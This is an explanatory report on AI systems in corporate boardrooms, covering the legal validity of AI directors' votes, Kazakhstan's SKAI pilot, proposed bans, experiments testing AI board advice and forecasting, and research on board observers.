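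On 1 December 2026 the government replaced the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who had promoted SKAI, with Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that Tokayev criticised ineffective boards, ordered a package of reforms within a month and called for Kazakhstan to develop its own AI. Those two demands have conflicting implications for SKAI, which Kemelova does not mention. Kassymbek cannot remove SKAI by himself, because that power belongs to the government as shareholder. In early December the pilot therefore appeared to be continuing, and its future was likely to depend on the reform package.

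### What happens if the vote is void

If a court decided that an AI director had never been a director, the decisions taken while it sat on the board would not all be invalid. Lawyers would have to go through the minutes and remove the AI from each count to see which ones stood.

They would start with the quorum, the minimum attendance a meeting needs to make decisions. Kazakh law requires it to be at least half of the board's members. In April 2026 Samruk-Kazyna's board had six human members and SKAI. If three of the humans and SKAI had attended a meeting, the fund could have counted four members out of seven. Without SKAI, the result depends on whether its seat counts. If the board had only six members, three would be exactly half and the meeting would be valid. If it had seven seats and the law counts the legally empty one, three would be too few. A company can avoid the question by never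 counting the AI towards a quorum.

Most decisions would stand without the AI's vote, since a single vote matters only when the humans are evenly or almost evenly split. But a motion that passed because the AI broke a tie would now count as failed. A motion that failed because the AI created a tie would now count as passed, so the company may have approved a purchase that everyone involved believes it rejected.

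Conflicts of interest make such results more likely because fewer people vote, so an AI vote could count most on the decisions that need the most care. Kazakh directors must abstain when they have an interest in a transaction. If Samruk-Kazyna's chairman and chief executive both had to abstain, the four independent directors would be the only people voting, and SKAI's vote would decide the matter if they split evenly. The board's business in 2025 included related-party transactions, in which a company deals with its owner or with other companies in its group.

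Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this approach to human members in 2013. It held that a supervisory board member whose election is void counts as a non-member in board votes, so a resolution is at risk only if it needed that member's vote to pass. In Britain, section 161 of the Companies Act keeps a director's acts valid despite a defect in the appointment. It may not cover an AI system, because it refers to "a person acting as a director", and the House of Lords held in Morris v Kanssen (1946) that an earlier version did not apply where there had been no real appointment. Delaware lets a company ratify acts it did not properly authorise. A lawful board could use that procedure to rescue a contract, but ratification would not make software a natural person.

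Outsiders who dealt with the company in good faith often have separate protection, so a bank would not automatically lose its loan agreement. The burden falls mainly on the company, which has to pay for the legal review and may face an opponent who wants to get out of a deal. Bond investors and buyers of businesses commonly ask for a lawyer's opinion that the board approved the deal properly, and a lawyer may refuse to give one if the approval depended on an AI vote.

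A board that inherits an AI director can fix most of this fairly easily. The human directors can meet with a quorum that doesn't count the AI, vote again on the important decisions and record the AI's output as advice. If they no longer agree with an earlier decision, they need legal advice before anyone acts on that decision.

### Bills to ban AI directors

Some American legislators want to make the ban explicit. Ohio House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar them from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company and void any such appointment. Responsibility for harm would stay with the people who own, develop or deploy the system. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by 31 December 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends.

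Missouri legislators proposed a similar measure, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, in 2025, but it did not pass that year. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah each enacted a narrower law between 2022 and 2024 that denies legal personhood to AI. Those laws do not mention corporate boards, but they rule out the argument that an AI system could qualify as a director by becoming a legal person.

A ban like Ohio's would change little for directors of ordinary companies in states that already require directors to be individuals. It would matter more for other posts. Delaware's section on officers, the senior executives a board appoints, does not include the words "natural person" or an equivalent. The manager of a limited liability company, a more flexible kind of business, can often be another company. A ban that covered officers and managers would settle whether a business could name an AI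 system as its chief financial officer, which is less clear than whether it could name one as a director.

### Letting a firm be a director

Other writers want to relax the requirement for human directors. Li's artificial fiduciaries would need a new legal status, but the law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson made a more modest proposal in *Boards-R-Us* (2014), later expanded into a book, *Outsourcing the Board* (2018). They would let a company hire another firm, a "board service provider", to fill some or all of its board seats. They were not writing mainly about AI. Companies already hire firms to audit their accounts and argue their lawsuits, so Bainbridge and Henderson asked why the law makes companies fill their boards with individuals working part-time.

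One proposal would let a specialist firm do the work of individual directors. Its proponents argue that the firm could assign full-time staff and bring in an expert on drug trials, for example, when the board needed one. An individual director gains little from extra effort, but a firm serving many companies would have a valuable reputation to protect. It would also have more money than a retired executive, so shareholders could recover more if they sued. The proposal would require a change to section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law.

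There are good reasons to hesitate before letting a firm serve as a director. The firm might go easy on managers to keep their business, as critics have long said of auditors. It might also be harder to hold anyone responsible, because the firm's employees could change from one meeting to the next. Britain had a related problem with corporate directors, some of which were shells that hid the people in charge, and legislated against them as a result.

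If a firm could be a director, AI could do a director's work without any change in its own legal status. The firm would hold the seat and owe a director's duties, while its software could do the analysis and in practice choose the vote. Shareholders could sue the firm, which answers the objection that nobody can sue a bot. The arrangement doesn't resolve who configures the system. It could also spread mistakes, since a provider that used one model for fifty boards might give all fifty the same bad advice about interest rates.

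Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has described a way to remove even the people inside the firm. A founder sets up a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that commits it to follow an algorithm, and then withdraws, leaving no human members. Other scholars dispute that courts would accept this. If courts did, and the law also allowed firms to be directors, a company with no human members could sit on a board. The law could prevent this by requiring each firm that serves as a director to name a human who is answerable for its votes and to hold enough insurance to pay a claim.

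### What is lawful now

The table shows the law as of December 2026 for ordinary companies limited by shares. Rules for banks, insurers and other regulated businesses may be stricter, and a company's articles may restrict who attends meetings.

| Role | Delaware | United Kingdom | Germany | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Adviser | Lawful if the directors still decide | Lawful if each director still exercises independent judgment | Lawful if each board still performs its own tasks | Lawful if members do not delegate their duties |
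| Observer | Lawful with the board's consent | Lawful with the board's consent | Safest for individual items; a permanent place on the supervisory board is doubtful | Probably lawful, because the rule on individuals covers only members |
| Voting member | Unlawful; a company cannot be a director either | Unlawful for AI; a company can be a director beside a human while section 156A is not in force | Unlawful on both boards | Unlawful in the regulator's view, though SKAI has kept its seat as a pilot |

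## Testing whether the AI's advice is good enough

Most companies can lawfully have an AI adviser, but finding out whether its advice is good is harder. The results of most board decisions take years to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened if the directors had chosen differently. Researchers have therefore tested things that are easier to measure, such as how well a discussion reads or how accurately an AI system predicts events.

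### Six human boards and one AI board

The best-known test comes from INSEAD's Corporate Governance Centre and Wharton's Mack Institute. In 2025 their researchers reported giving the same business case to six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents. According to INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the agents followed standard board procedure and debated one another autonomously, using a structured memory system.

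According to Stern, the boards worked from the same agenda in a two-hour meeting, which produced a transcript. The human boards then assessed themselves, and independent human experts and AI assessors graded all seven boards. They used eight criteria: decision quality, how practical the decisions were to implement, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration, and the chair's performance.

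The AI board did better on almost all of them. The assessors complained that the human directors discussed options without settling on a strategy, rarely set concrete targets and had not engaged much with the papers. The AI agents cited figures from the documents, noticed inconsistencies between them and ended with clear next steps. They did worse on informal parts of governance, such as building trust.

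These grades cover only the meeting and what it produced. Nobody carried out the decisions, so the experiment cannot show that the AI board chose better. Several of the criteria also reward things language models do easily, such as quoting the papers and giving everyone a turn, and a board can run a tidy meeting and still pick the wrong market. AI assessors may favour writing that resembles their own, although the human experts also rated the humans' decision quality low. The experiment had only one AI board, so it cannot show whether a second run would have reached the same decision.

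The human boards existed only for the exercise. Directors whose own company was at stake might have read the papers more carefully, although many real directors do not read theirs closely. The researchers recommend using AI boards to rehearse discussions and test options, not to replace directors. One of them, Valery Yakubovich of Wharton, told Stern that he could not see when anyone would be sure that AI would avoid major or obvious mistakes.

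### Trials inside two companies

In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves (2025) describe taking ChatGPT into Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with revenue of $85 million. They joined executive meetings from October 2023, when the company was making unusually large decisions. The executives outsourced all production, decided to sell a sewing factory in Slovakia and entered the American market.

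The researchers used ChatGPT in three ways. They gave it the agenda and shared its suggestions as each item came up, prompted it about points the executives had just raised during meetings, and asked it leftover questions afterwards. They tried at least two variations of each method and then interviewed the two brothers who run the firm.

When the researchers just pasted in an agenda or a question, the executives found the answers commonplace. The answers became useful when a person with strategy experience, but no special knowledge of the firm, steered the conversation. Waiting for the clumsy tool helped most, because it made the executives stop and think. They had worked together for decades and could almost finish each other's sentences. The pauses mattered most in the emotional debate about closing a factory that had stood at the company's headquarters for more than 50 years. A faster,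 smoother system might lose this benefit, and a good human facilitator might provide it without any AI.

ChatGPT's long lists also made the executives less careful. Before one announcement, it listed many factors to consider but left out the legal implications. The executives might normally have raised these themselves, but they had started to assume the lists were complete. They fixed the problem afterwards.

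The trial had no comparison meetings without AI, and most of the evidence that the AI helped is the opinion of people who had agreed to take part. Stadler and Reeves do not report whether outsourcing or the American launch succeeded. The complaint about bland answers may be out of date, since the trial used GPT-4. Newer models could worsen the false sense of completeness, because people find a better list easier to trust.

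*The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026), published by New Zealand's Institute of Directors, reports a more recent case. Brandon Hutcheson of the technology supplier HSO described an unnamed European family company, almost 200 years old, that gave an AI system a board seat without a vote. For the first six months, the system gave the board no input while it followed meetings and processed old minutes, reports and even directors' private notes.

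The team then used the board's own records to show that two long-serving executives had written more than 80% of the forward-looking figures, and that revenue forecasts had run 12% too high on average. On contested items, one director in three had written down doubts without voicing them. Hutcheson said that finding all this had required traceable records but not AI.

After that, the board used the system at every meeting. It made no recommendations but measured who spoke, how often people challenged each other and how quickly they agreed. Within four meetings, the share of talking time taken by the two people who talked most fell from nearly two-thirds to well under half. The board also sent two recommendations back for more evidence.

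One decision concerned a €140 million plan to automate two plants. The system traced the directors' resistance to a failed project 20 years earlier, which came up 17 times in a decade of minutes. It missed what the plant meant to the local town, where the company was the largest employer. A director from the family's third generation raised this, and the board changed the rollout.

Hutcheson has an interest in the story, and some of his figures are less reliable than they sound. He said that when the board had put off a project or insisted on a pilot, it had been right only two times in ten, at an estimated cost of €380 million. That estimate depends on what the delayed projects would have earned, which nobody can observe. He also reported that the gap between directors' private notes and their spoken views had almost disappeared, and concluded that directors were now voicing their dissent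 in meetings. He may be right, but directors who know that a system reads their private notes may instead have stopped writing down their doubts.

### Predicting events and running simulated companies

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared AI and human predictions with real outcomes. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models judged every pair of projects in both orders, which makes 870 comparisons and produces a full ranking. Using the same information, 346 managers made the same kind of comparison. Three investors with business degrees also ranked all the projects, under supervision and without technology.

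When the fundraising ended, the researchers compared each ranking with the amounts raised. They used rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for one no better than chance. The humans scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human. Teams that combined human and AI forecasts did no better than the best model alone.

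This is good evidence that AI can predict better than experienced people who have the same information, but weaker evidence about boards. Raising money from the public is not the same as earning a return, the managers had no stake in the projects, and a board's own actions affect whether its plans succeed. A board also has to choose its system before it knows which one will do best, though that matters less here because several models beat all the humans.

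AI systems have done less well at running a company over time. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models managed a simulated software start-up for 500 days, setting prices, buying advertising and negotiating with customers. Each model started with $1 million and could see only what a real manager might see. Even counting each model's best of three runs, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million, and a simple program that followed fixed rules beat every model.

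*CEO Arena* (2026) ran eight models against each other in simulated markets, then replaced each model in turn with a company run by fixed rules. The researchers had picked those rules after a search across 75 other simulated worlds, so a rule-based opponent can be stronger than readers might expect.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) compared AI systems with two senior finance professionals in a simulation of allocating a company's resources. The humans did far better. A small Qwen model scored 4.9 times as high as one more than 40 times its size, so a board cannot assume that a bigger model will give better advice. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) mentions a "conservative default" in models' decisions but has no human scores for comparison.

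In an earlier simulation, a 2024 experiment by Cambridge researchers, GPT-4o played the head of a car company. It beat the human players on market share and profit but coped badly with unpredictable events, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). heise online's *AI as boss* reports that the researchers set GPT-4o against the best two students and the best two managers.

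These simulations are a reason not to let an AI system run a business unsupervised. They are less relevant to an adviser that examines a few large proposals a year, and developers have since released stronger models. They also suggest making a habit of comparing AI with a simple rule as well as with people.

### When the chief executive has AI too

None of these tests covers the chief executive's own use of AI. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025, revised August 2026), Ferreira and Li use a formal model to show how AI advice that the chief executive gets privately could weaken a board even if the directors never use AI.

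In the model, a chief executive finds a problem, such as a possible deal, and tries to assess it. The problem's difficulty and the chief executive's knowledge are both random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The chief executive succeeds if their knowledge at least matches the difficulty, which happens half the time. They then check the answer and learn whether it was right.

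A chief executive who has failed to solve a problem can ask the board for help. The directors can solve any problem, but helping distracts them from other duties, so it is worthwhile only some of the time. Asking also reveals weakness, because a chief executive who has failed has, on average, a one in three chance of solving the next problem alone, compared with one in two for an outside hire. A fully independent board would therefore dismiss anyone who asked for help, and a chief executive who expected this might not ask.

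Shareholders deal with this by choosing a board that is friendlier to the chief executive. Ferreira and Li measure independence as the probability that the board is willing to dismiss a chief executive who has revealed a failure. Asking for help is worthwhile if

(*b* − *a*) × *w* ≥ *p* × *J*

where *b* is the chance that the board's help succeeds, *a* is the chance that private AI solves a problem that has defeated the chief executive, *w* is the bonus for success, *p* is the chance of dismissal after asking, and *J* is what keeping the job is worth to the chief executive. The left side is the extra bonus the chief executive can expect from asking the board instead of the AI, and the right side is the expected cost of asking. Without AI, *a* is zero.

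Now suppose the chief executive gets an AI system that can solve any problem up to a difficulty of 0.6 but does not make the chief executive any more skilled. The AI solves 60% of all problems but only 36% of those the chief executive fails, because those tend to be harder. Since the chief executive fails on 50% of all problems, the AI reduces the share that needs the board by 18 percentage points, from 50% to 32%.

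The effect on the company is easier to see in money. Ferreira and Li's charts use illustrative numbers, which translate as follows if a correct assessment is worth $100 million. The job is worth $4.8 million to the chief executive, the effort of finding a deal costs them the equivalent of $2 million, and the board's help works 60% of the time. Their formulas then give these results:

| | Without AI | With private AI that solves 36% of failures |
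|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a correct assessment | $4.0 million | $2.9 million |
| Chance of dismissal after asking for help | 50% | 15% |
| Extra bonus expected from asking the board | $2.4 million | $0.7 million |
| Expected cost of asking | $2.4 million | $0.7 million |

If the company kept the old terms after the AI arrived, asking the board would bring the chief executive only $0.96 million in extra bonus (24% of $4 million) and still cost $2.4 million, so the chief executive would use the AI and say nothing. To prevent this, shareholders make the board much less likely to dismiss anyone. Because the job is safer, the chief executive will look for deals for a smaller bonus.

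With these new terms, the chief executive still takes every failure to the board, which means 50% of problems rather than only the 32% that the AI cannot solve. Ferreira and Li attribute the damage to "AI's availability, not its use". The company has to keep weak chief executives it would otherwise replace, and its profit falls. The chief executives are no better off, because lower pay cancels out the extra security. If AI also makes the chief executive more skilled, independence and pay still fall, but the added skill raises profit.

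Giving the board its own AI helps only partly. If it makes the directors better advisers, the chief executive has more reason to consult them, and shareholders can appoint a more independent board. But if the board's advice and the chief executive's private AI improve by the same amount, board independence still falls, because the bonus shrinks as the private AI improves, leaving less money to reward the chief executive for consulting the board.

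In the model, using AI to monitor the chief executive makes no difference, because the chief executive already reports any failures the board might discover by itself. This weakens the case for using an AI observer mainly as a watchdog, but the result assumes that shareholders have already made honesty worthwhile for the chief executive. If a chief executive is hiding bad news, a second source of information could be very valuable.

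Four assumptions do most of the work:

- The chief executive uses AI privately, and the company can neither forbid this nor see it.
- The board's help is better than the AI's. Once that stops being true, the chief executive has no reason to consult the board.
- There is a limit on severance pay. Without one, the company could compensate chief executives who lost their jobs after admitting failure, and could keep a fully independent board when replacing a weak chief executive was worth more than the job was to them.
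- The chief executive has no time to check the AI's answer. With more time, they could try the AI first and take only the remaining 32% of problems to the board.

The assumption that the board is better than the AI looks the least secure, because AI is improving quickly. Ferreira and Li don't test their predictions on real boards, but they cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) that support part of the mechanism. When people could see an AI answer, they largely stopped saying "I don't know", answered less accurately and became more confident.

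A board can reduce the secrecy by asking executives to attach any AI advice they received to their major proposals, and by not treating every request for help as a sign of incompetence. Executives could still leave out advice they would rather not share.

### A trial before the appointment

None of the published tests covers the decisions a particular board has to make, so a board should run its own trial before it gives an AI system a role. Bana and Julka suggest using AI to re-examine old decisions and assess whether another strategy would have worked better. The board can also use records of those decisions to test the AI itself, provided the AI has had no access to their outcomes.

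Language models learn from enormous collections of text that include news, court rulings and company reports. If a board asked a current model whether Block should have bought the music service Tidal, the model might advise against it because it had read that a judge called the deal terrible. The advice would seem wise even though the model hadn't assessed the deal itself. Researchers call this problem training-data leakage.

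Removing the company's name and keeping the outcome secret do not rule out hindsight. The model may recognise the deal from its details, and its training data may include later events that the directors could not have known about. Suppose a private company signed a long office lease in 2019 and never told anyone how it went. The training data of a later model would still show that a pandemic emptied offices the following year.

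Csaszar and colleagues used projects that launched after the models' training data ended and whose results nobody yet knew, so the results could not have been in that data. A board can do something similar with decisions made after the training data ended whose outcomes are now known. It should ask the supplier for the training cutoff date in writing, turn off web search during the trial, and remove documents written after each test decision from the company files the system can read. SKAI, for instance, draws on its board's decisions since 2008, and later minutes in an archive like that could reveal the results of earlier decisions.

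The cut-off date may leave few usable cases, since a new model's training data can be less than a year old and a merger takes longer than that to succeed or fail. The board can get more cases by testing forecasts instead of whole decisions. One proposal may contain a dozen forecasts, such as next quarter's sales, the date a factory will open or whether a regulator will approve a deal. Testing forecasts also avoids the problem with Hutcheson's estimate of €380 million, because the board doesn't have to guess what a rejected project would have earned.

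Directors' own judgments must be recorded at the time of the decision, because people who know the result tend to remember having expected it. Minutes usually record what the board decided, not how confident each director was. A board without such records can start now. For the next six months, each director can privately write down a probability for each forecast before the discussion, while the AI works from the same papers and its answers stay sealed. This takes longer than a test on past decisions, but it rules out leakage. A board that wants a quicker test can have an outsider write fictional cases. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) took a similar approach, using new puzzles so that AI agents could not have seen the solutions.

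The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a director gives an 80% chance that a factory will open on time, the AI gives 60%, and the factory opens late. The director scores 0.64 and the AI 0.36. Lower scores are better, and the AI's is lower because it was less confident in the wrong outcome. The board averages each forecaster's scores over all the forecasts.

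It should also score a simple rule for comparison. Revenue forecasts at Hutcheson's family company were 12% too high on average, so dividing each one by 1.12 could have improved them. An AI system whose forecasts are no more accurate than the corrected ones adds little to the board's revenue forecasting.

Small trials can easily mislead. Suppose the AI gets 14 of 20 yes-or-no forecasts right and the directors' majority view gets 11. They might have disagreed on nine, with the AI right on six and the directors on three. If both were equally good, the AI would still be right on six or more of those nine about a quarter of the time. A result like that might justify a longer trial but not a permanent seat.

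A board needs an adviser to raise important issues as well as to predict accurately. Giesswein's executives needed someone to mention the law, and the family company needed someone to mention the town. For each past decision, a person who was not involved can list the issues that turned out to matter and count how many the AI raised and how many the directors raised. The system may be worth having if it raises issues the directors missed, even if it predicts no better than they do. This test also suits a system that is deliberately one-sided. Birchall mentions a director who asks AI to argue against every deal, and scoring that system on how often the deals failed would make no sense.

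The independent directors should choose the cases and set the pass mark before they see any results. They should include every major proposal from the period, because a supplier or chief executive could pick only cases that make the AI look good. The trial should use the same version of the AI, with the same instructions, that the board plans to use. If directors record their views before and after seeing the AI's advice, the trial can also show whether they change correct answers to match its wrong ones. Deals in which the supplier has an interest need a separate test, because there may be too few of them for slanted advice to lower the average score much.

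If the supplier replaces the model, the board needs to repeat the trial and may not be able to reuse the old cases. The new model's training data will probably run to a later date, so it may include their answers.

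## Deciding whether a seat without a vote is worth having: the evidence on human observers

A successful trial shows that an AI system gives useful advice, but not that it should attend board meetings, since a written report might have been just as useful. Some evidence on whether attendance helps comes from human observers. Most of it concerns venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, and activist investors, who buy shares in listed companies to press for changes.

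### Why investors want observers

An observer lets an investor follow a board's work and ask its directors questions without taking on a director's duties, and with less risk of a lawsuit. Packin and Alon-Beck (2024), in *The Board Whisperers*, add a regulatory motive. American law limits who may sit on the boards of competing companies, provides for review of foreign investment in companies that matter to national security, and imposes strict duties on managers of pension money. An observer seat looked like a way to stay close to a company without triggering these rules.

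That advantage has shrunk. Packin and Alon-Beck's main example in *Board Observers* was Microsoft, which took an observer seat at OpenAI in November 2023, during the turmoil over its chief executive's removal. They record that Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024 after regulators took an interest. Apple had seemed likely to get a similar seat but did not take one. According to a Financial Times report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, OpenAI planned regular meetings with Microsoft, Apple and two of its investors instead, so a partner can evidently get some of the access without the seat.

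Other investors take an observer seat because they cannot get a directorship. Gasaway and Winter, in *The Board Observer*, explain that founders have become more reluctant to give up directorships while financing rounds have grown. The lead investor in a round may get a directorship, but the rest generally get an observer or quarterly updates from management. Lenders to struggling companies want observers because they need information more often than the usual financial reports provide it. The US government may also use observer rights to follow projects it invests in without running them, according to Cravath's *M&A, Activism and Corporate Governance* (2026).

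The best figure on how common observers are comes from a late-2023 survey of 147 finance chiefs at American venture funds, in which 82% of the funds used observers and 21% planned to appoint more. Every fund with more than $500 million under management used them. The 82% is a share of funds, so a fund with one observer among 30 companies counts the same as a fund with 30 observers. Gasaway and Winter call observers "exceedingly rare" in listed companies, because these companies must publish regular reports and their shareholders have other ways to apply pressure. Lenders' observers are also unusual. *The Impact Observer* (Packin and Alon-Beck, 2026) cites a count of 15 borrowers that agreed to a lender's observer between 2011 and 2020, and 14 more in 2021.

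### Activists' observers in listed companies

In *Are Boardroom Observers White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (2026), Choonsik Lee and Maniraj Muthyala of the University of Rhode Island studied the few listed companies where activists did appoint observers. They started from Schedule 13D filings, which investors must submit to the American securities regulator after buying more than 5% of a listed company's shares with the aim of influencing it. Investors often use the filing to disclose whether they have negotiated a directorship, an observer seat or neither. Lee and Muthyala measured the abnormal return, the part of a share price movement that the wider market does not explain, when these filings came out.

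Shares did worse when the activist announced a right to appoint an observer than they would have otherwise. The result held across several measures of abnormal returns and after the researchers controlled for many other factors.

Shareholders may still have made money, because activism tends to lift share prices. *Hedge Fund Activism, Voice and Value Creation* (2025), which covers 1,025 cases between 2005 and 2013, links the date a fund voices its demands to positive abnormal returns. If an ordinary campaign raised the price by 3% and one with an observer raised it by 1%, the observer's effect would be minus two percentage points even though the shares had gone up. Lee and Muthyala's summary of their paper gives the direction of the effect but not its size or the number of observers, so a board cannot use it to estimate what a seat is worth.

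Lee and Muthyala attribute the negative reaction to observers' lack of a director's vote, duties and legal exposure, which leaves them with less power and less reason to push for hard changes. Shareholders may also see the appointment as a sign that the activist has settled for little. The reaction was worse when the activist had already run a campaign at the same company, which is consistent with stalled negotiations, but Lee and Muthyala also found a negative effect apart from that history.

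### Separating the observer from the company

Activists may settle for observer seats at companies they already expect to do badly, in which case the company's weakness would explain the fall. Lee and Muthyala tried to rule this out by looking at where each activist was based. They argue that activists from regions with many securities class actions accept observer seats more often because they have more to fear from becoming directors. Lawsuits in an activist's region should not otherwise affect a target company elsewhere, so if these activists' targets do worse, the observer seats are the likely reason. The effect of observer seats remained negative on this test.

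Some invented numbers show how the method works and how it could fail. Suppose activists from litigious regions take observer seats in 10% of their campaigns, other activists do so in 4%, and the first group's average abnormal return is 0.3 percentage points lower. If observer seats cause the whole difference in returns, each seat lowers the abnormal return by 0.3 ÷ 0.06, or 5 percentage points. But if 0.2 of those 0.3 points arose because funds in litigious regions pick weaker companies, each seat lowers it by only 0.1 ÷ 0.06, or about 1.7 points, and a difference in stock-picking too small to notice has tripled the estimate.

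Such a difference is easy to imagine, because hedge funds cluster in a few cities, and a New York fund may differ from a Texan one in size, skill or taste in companies. Some activists buy shares in companies close to home, where the same legal climate affects the target. Fear of lawsuits might also change how hard an activist pushes, whatever kind of seat it takes. Listed companies also have so few observers that the activist's region may account for too few appointments to give a precise estimate.

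Companies with activists' observers also did poorly later. They were less likely to attract a takeover and more likely to go into liquidation or leave the stock exchange. Their return on assets, a measure of profitability, tended to decline, though Lee and Muthyala accept that this does not prove the observers caused the decline.

Much of what shareholders gain from activism comes from takeovers. *Does Adding an Activist to the Board Improve Shareholder Returns?* (Suvanto, Flaherty and colleagues, 2026) examined 634 American settlements between companies and activists from 2010 to 2024. Over the next three years, the companies trailed the S&P 500 by 7.1% on average, but those that sold themselves in that time beat the market by more than 15%.

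Their figures also make it harder to blame the observer's lack of a vote. In 303 of the settlements, the activist fund put at least one of its own executives on the board, and 29.0% of those companies were sold within three years. The other 331 companies added only independent directors, and 27.8% were sold. Returns were similar, at 6.5% and 7.8% below the index respectively. Giving the fund's own executives a vote made little difference, probably because one or two directors cannot outvote the rest of the board. But every settlement in the sample added voting directors, so the research does not test observers directly. The researchers also work for firms that advise companies facing activists, and the finding suits those clients.

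Shareholders may dislike observers partly because they fear leaks. *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* (2019) reports how share prices reacted to settlements with activist hedge funds. Coffee put their number at 475 in a presentation of the research. The abnormal return over five days was 4.2% when all the new directors came from outside the hedge fund, and 1.97% when they included a fund employee. It was 2.02% when the settlement explicitly restricted information sharing, and 0.42% when it did not. After activist directors joined, the gap between the shares' buying and selling prices widened, which tends to happen when traders fear that someone knows more than they do. An activist's observer hears the same confidential information as a director, and usually only a contract stops the observer from sharing it.

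Share price reactions to an announcement only reflect what investors expect, though. Investors reacted much better to outside directors than to the funds' own people, yet in Suvanto and colleagues' sample the companies that took the funds' people did slightly better over three years. Investors' first reaction to an observer could also be wrong.

### Observers in start-ups

Packin and Alon-Beck have a much higher opinion of observers, whom they see as intermediaries who bring an investor's experience to a start-up's board and keep the investor informed. In *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?* (2024), they credit observers with guiding strategy discreetly while leaving founders their freedom. Their 2026 article proposes an "impact observer" who would warn directors when a company drifts from its social mission or neglects long-term risks. They argue that someone who has no vote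 to defend and little fear of a lawsuit can ask blunter questions than a director can.

Their evidence shows that investors like observers, but it doesn't show that companies do better with them. The 2026 article includes a survey of 11 people at a New York University conference on impact investing. Six thought the main benefit of an impact observer would be expertise without wider legal liability, and eight worried most that the role would be symbolic. The article also states that venture-backed companies with observers had fewer losses from cyber incidents, citing the survey of venture funds. But according to one of the article's own footnotes, that survey collected no performance measures, such as how often companies detected cyber problems, so the claim deserves little weight.

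Observers could still be useful in start-ups and disappointing in listed companies, because investors in each have different alternatives to an observer seat. An activist in a listed company may give up a chance at a directorship by accepting one, whereas a smaller investor in a start-up might otherwise get only quarterly updates. Start-ups also publish little, so an observer learns more by attending their board meetings.

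A start-up's founders also have a practical reason to listen to an observer. The Corporate Governance Institute's *What is a board observer?* points out that the observer represents an investor who can put in more money or withdraw it. Founders who will need another round of funding next year cannot easily ignore the observer. The lack of a vote matters less if the board normally decides by consensus. Even when the board votes, an observer may need to persuade only one director. According to *Board Dynamics over Startup Life Cycle*, independent directors typically join after the second financing and hold the tie-breaking vote between founders and investors.

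Some people in the start-up world want observers to be less active. *The Proper Role of the Board Observer*, a practitioner's blog post, compares them to Victorian children, who should be "seen and not heard". Founders and investors bargain hard over who gets a directorship, and an observer who behaves like a director undermines the agreement they reached.

A government can give an observer influence too. When the Israeli company Nano Dimension agreed to buy Desktop Metal, whose 3D printers have military and nuclear uses, American officials drafted security terms that required an observer with US citizenship to check compliance with rules on exports and information security. Nano objected that this person would really serve the US government. A Delaware court rejected the objection in 2025, holding that monitoring without a vote or authority over policy did not amount to control of the business.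 The company would still have had good reason to heed the observer's warnings, because the government could act on them.

### What carries over to an AI observer

An AI observer also has no vote and no duties. Unlike most human observers, it has no investment or reputation to protect and no funding to withhold. But it reads the whole board pack, which many people don't do.

The fall in share price is the finding least likely to apply to AI observers. Part of it probably reflects investors' disappointment that an activist settled for less than a directorship, and they would have no such reason for disappointment if a board added an AI observer by choice. They would have one if a dissident shareholder had asked for a directorship and the company offered an AI observer instead. Too few listed companies have appointed AI observers for anyone to run a comparable study.

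The concern that a seat without a vote will be symbolic applies more strongly to AI observers than to human ones. If directors ignore a fund's observer, the fund can sell its shares, oppose their re-election or refuse to invest again, whereas an AI observer that nobody backs can only repeat its warning.

Lee and Muthyala's point about incentives applies only partly to AI systems. A person who faces no lawsuit may prepare less thoroughly, but legal risk does not affect how thoroughly an AI system reads a long document. The supplier, however, may well test and update the system less carefully if it has little to lose.

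Packin and Alon-Beck's point about candour also applies to AI, which has no career to protect. But directors may take a human observer's objection seriously because the observer risks something by making it. A fund that opposes a founder's favourite deal could damage a valuable relationship, so the directors can infer that its objection is sincere. An AI system can produce a dozen objections to every proposal with little effort or risk, so directors would need another reason to take them seriously, such as a record of more accurate forecasts than their own.

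An AI observer can supply expertise, the benefit that most of the New York respondents valued, but it does not need to attend board meetings to do so. It can act as an intermediary only if it is connected to an investor. A system that reports only to the board does not bring an investor's experience or expose the company's secrets to an investor. Giving an investor access to the system's information restores both the benefit of that connection and the risk of leaks.

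Directors may also speak less freely in front of an observer, which Packin and Alon-Beck list as a subject for further research. An AI observer could make this worse, because its transcripts might reach a court. But if nobody outside the board can question the AI or read its records, directors may mind it less than they would mind an investor's employee.

In the invented example of the $200 million purchase, the AI observer has the backing of the shareholder that placed it there. That shareholder owns 40% of the shares, so directors who reject the observer's valuation are opposing the largest voter at the next election. They may defer to the valuation for that reason, whether it is good or bad. They should give it the same weight as the shareholder's own opinion of a business that the shareholder is trying to sell them.

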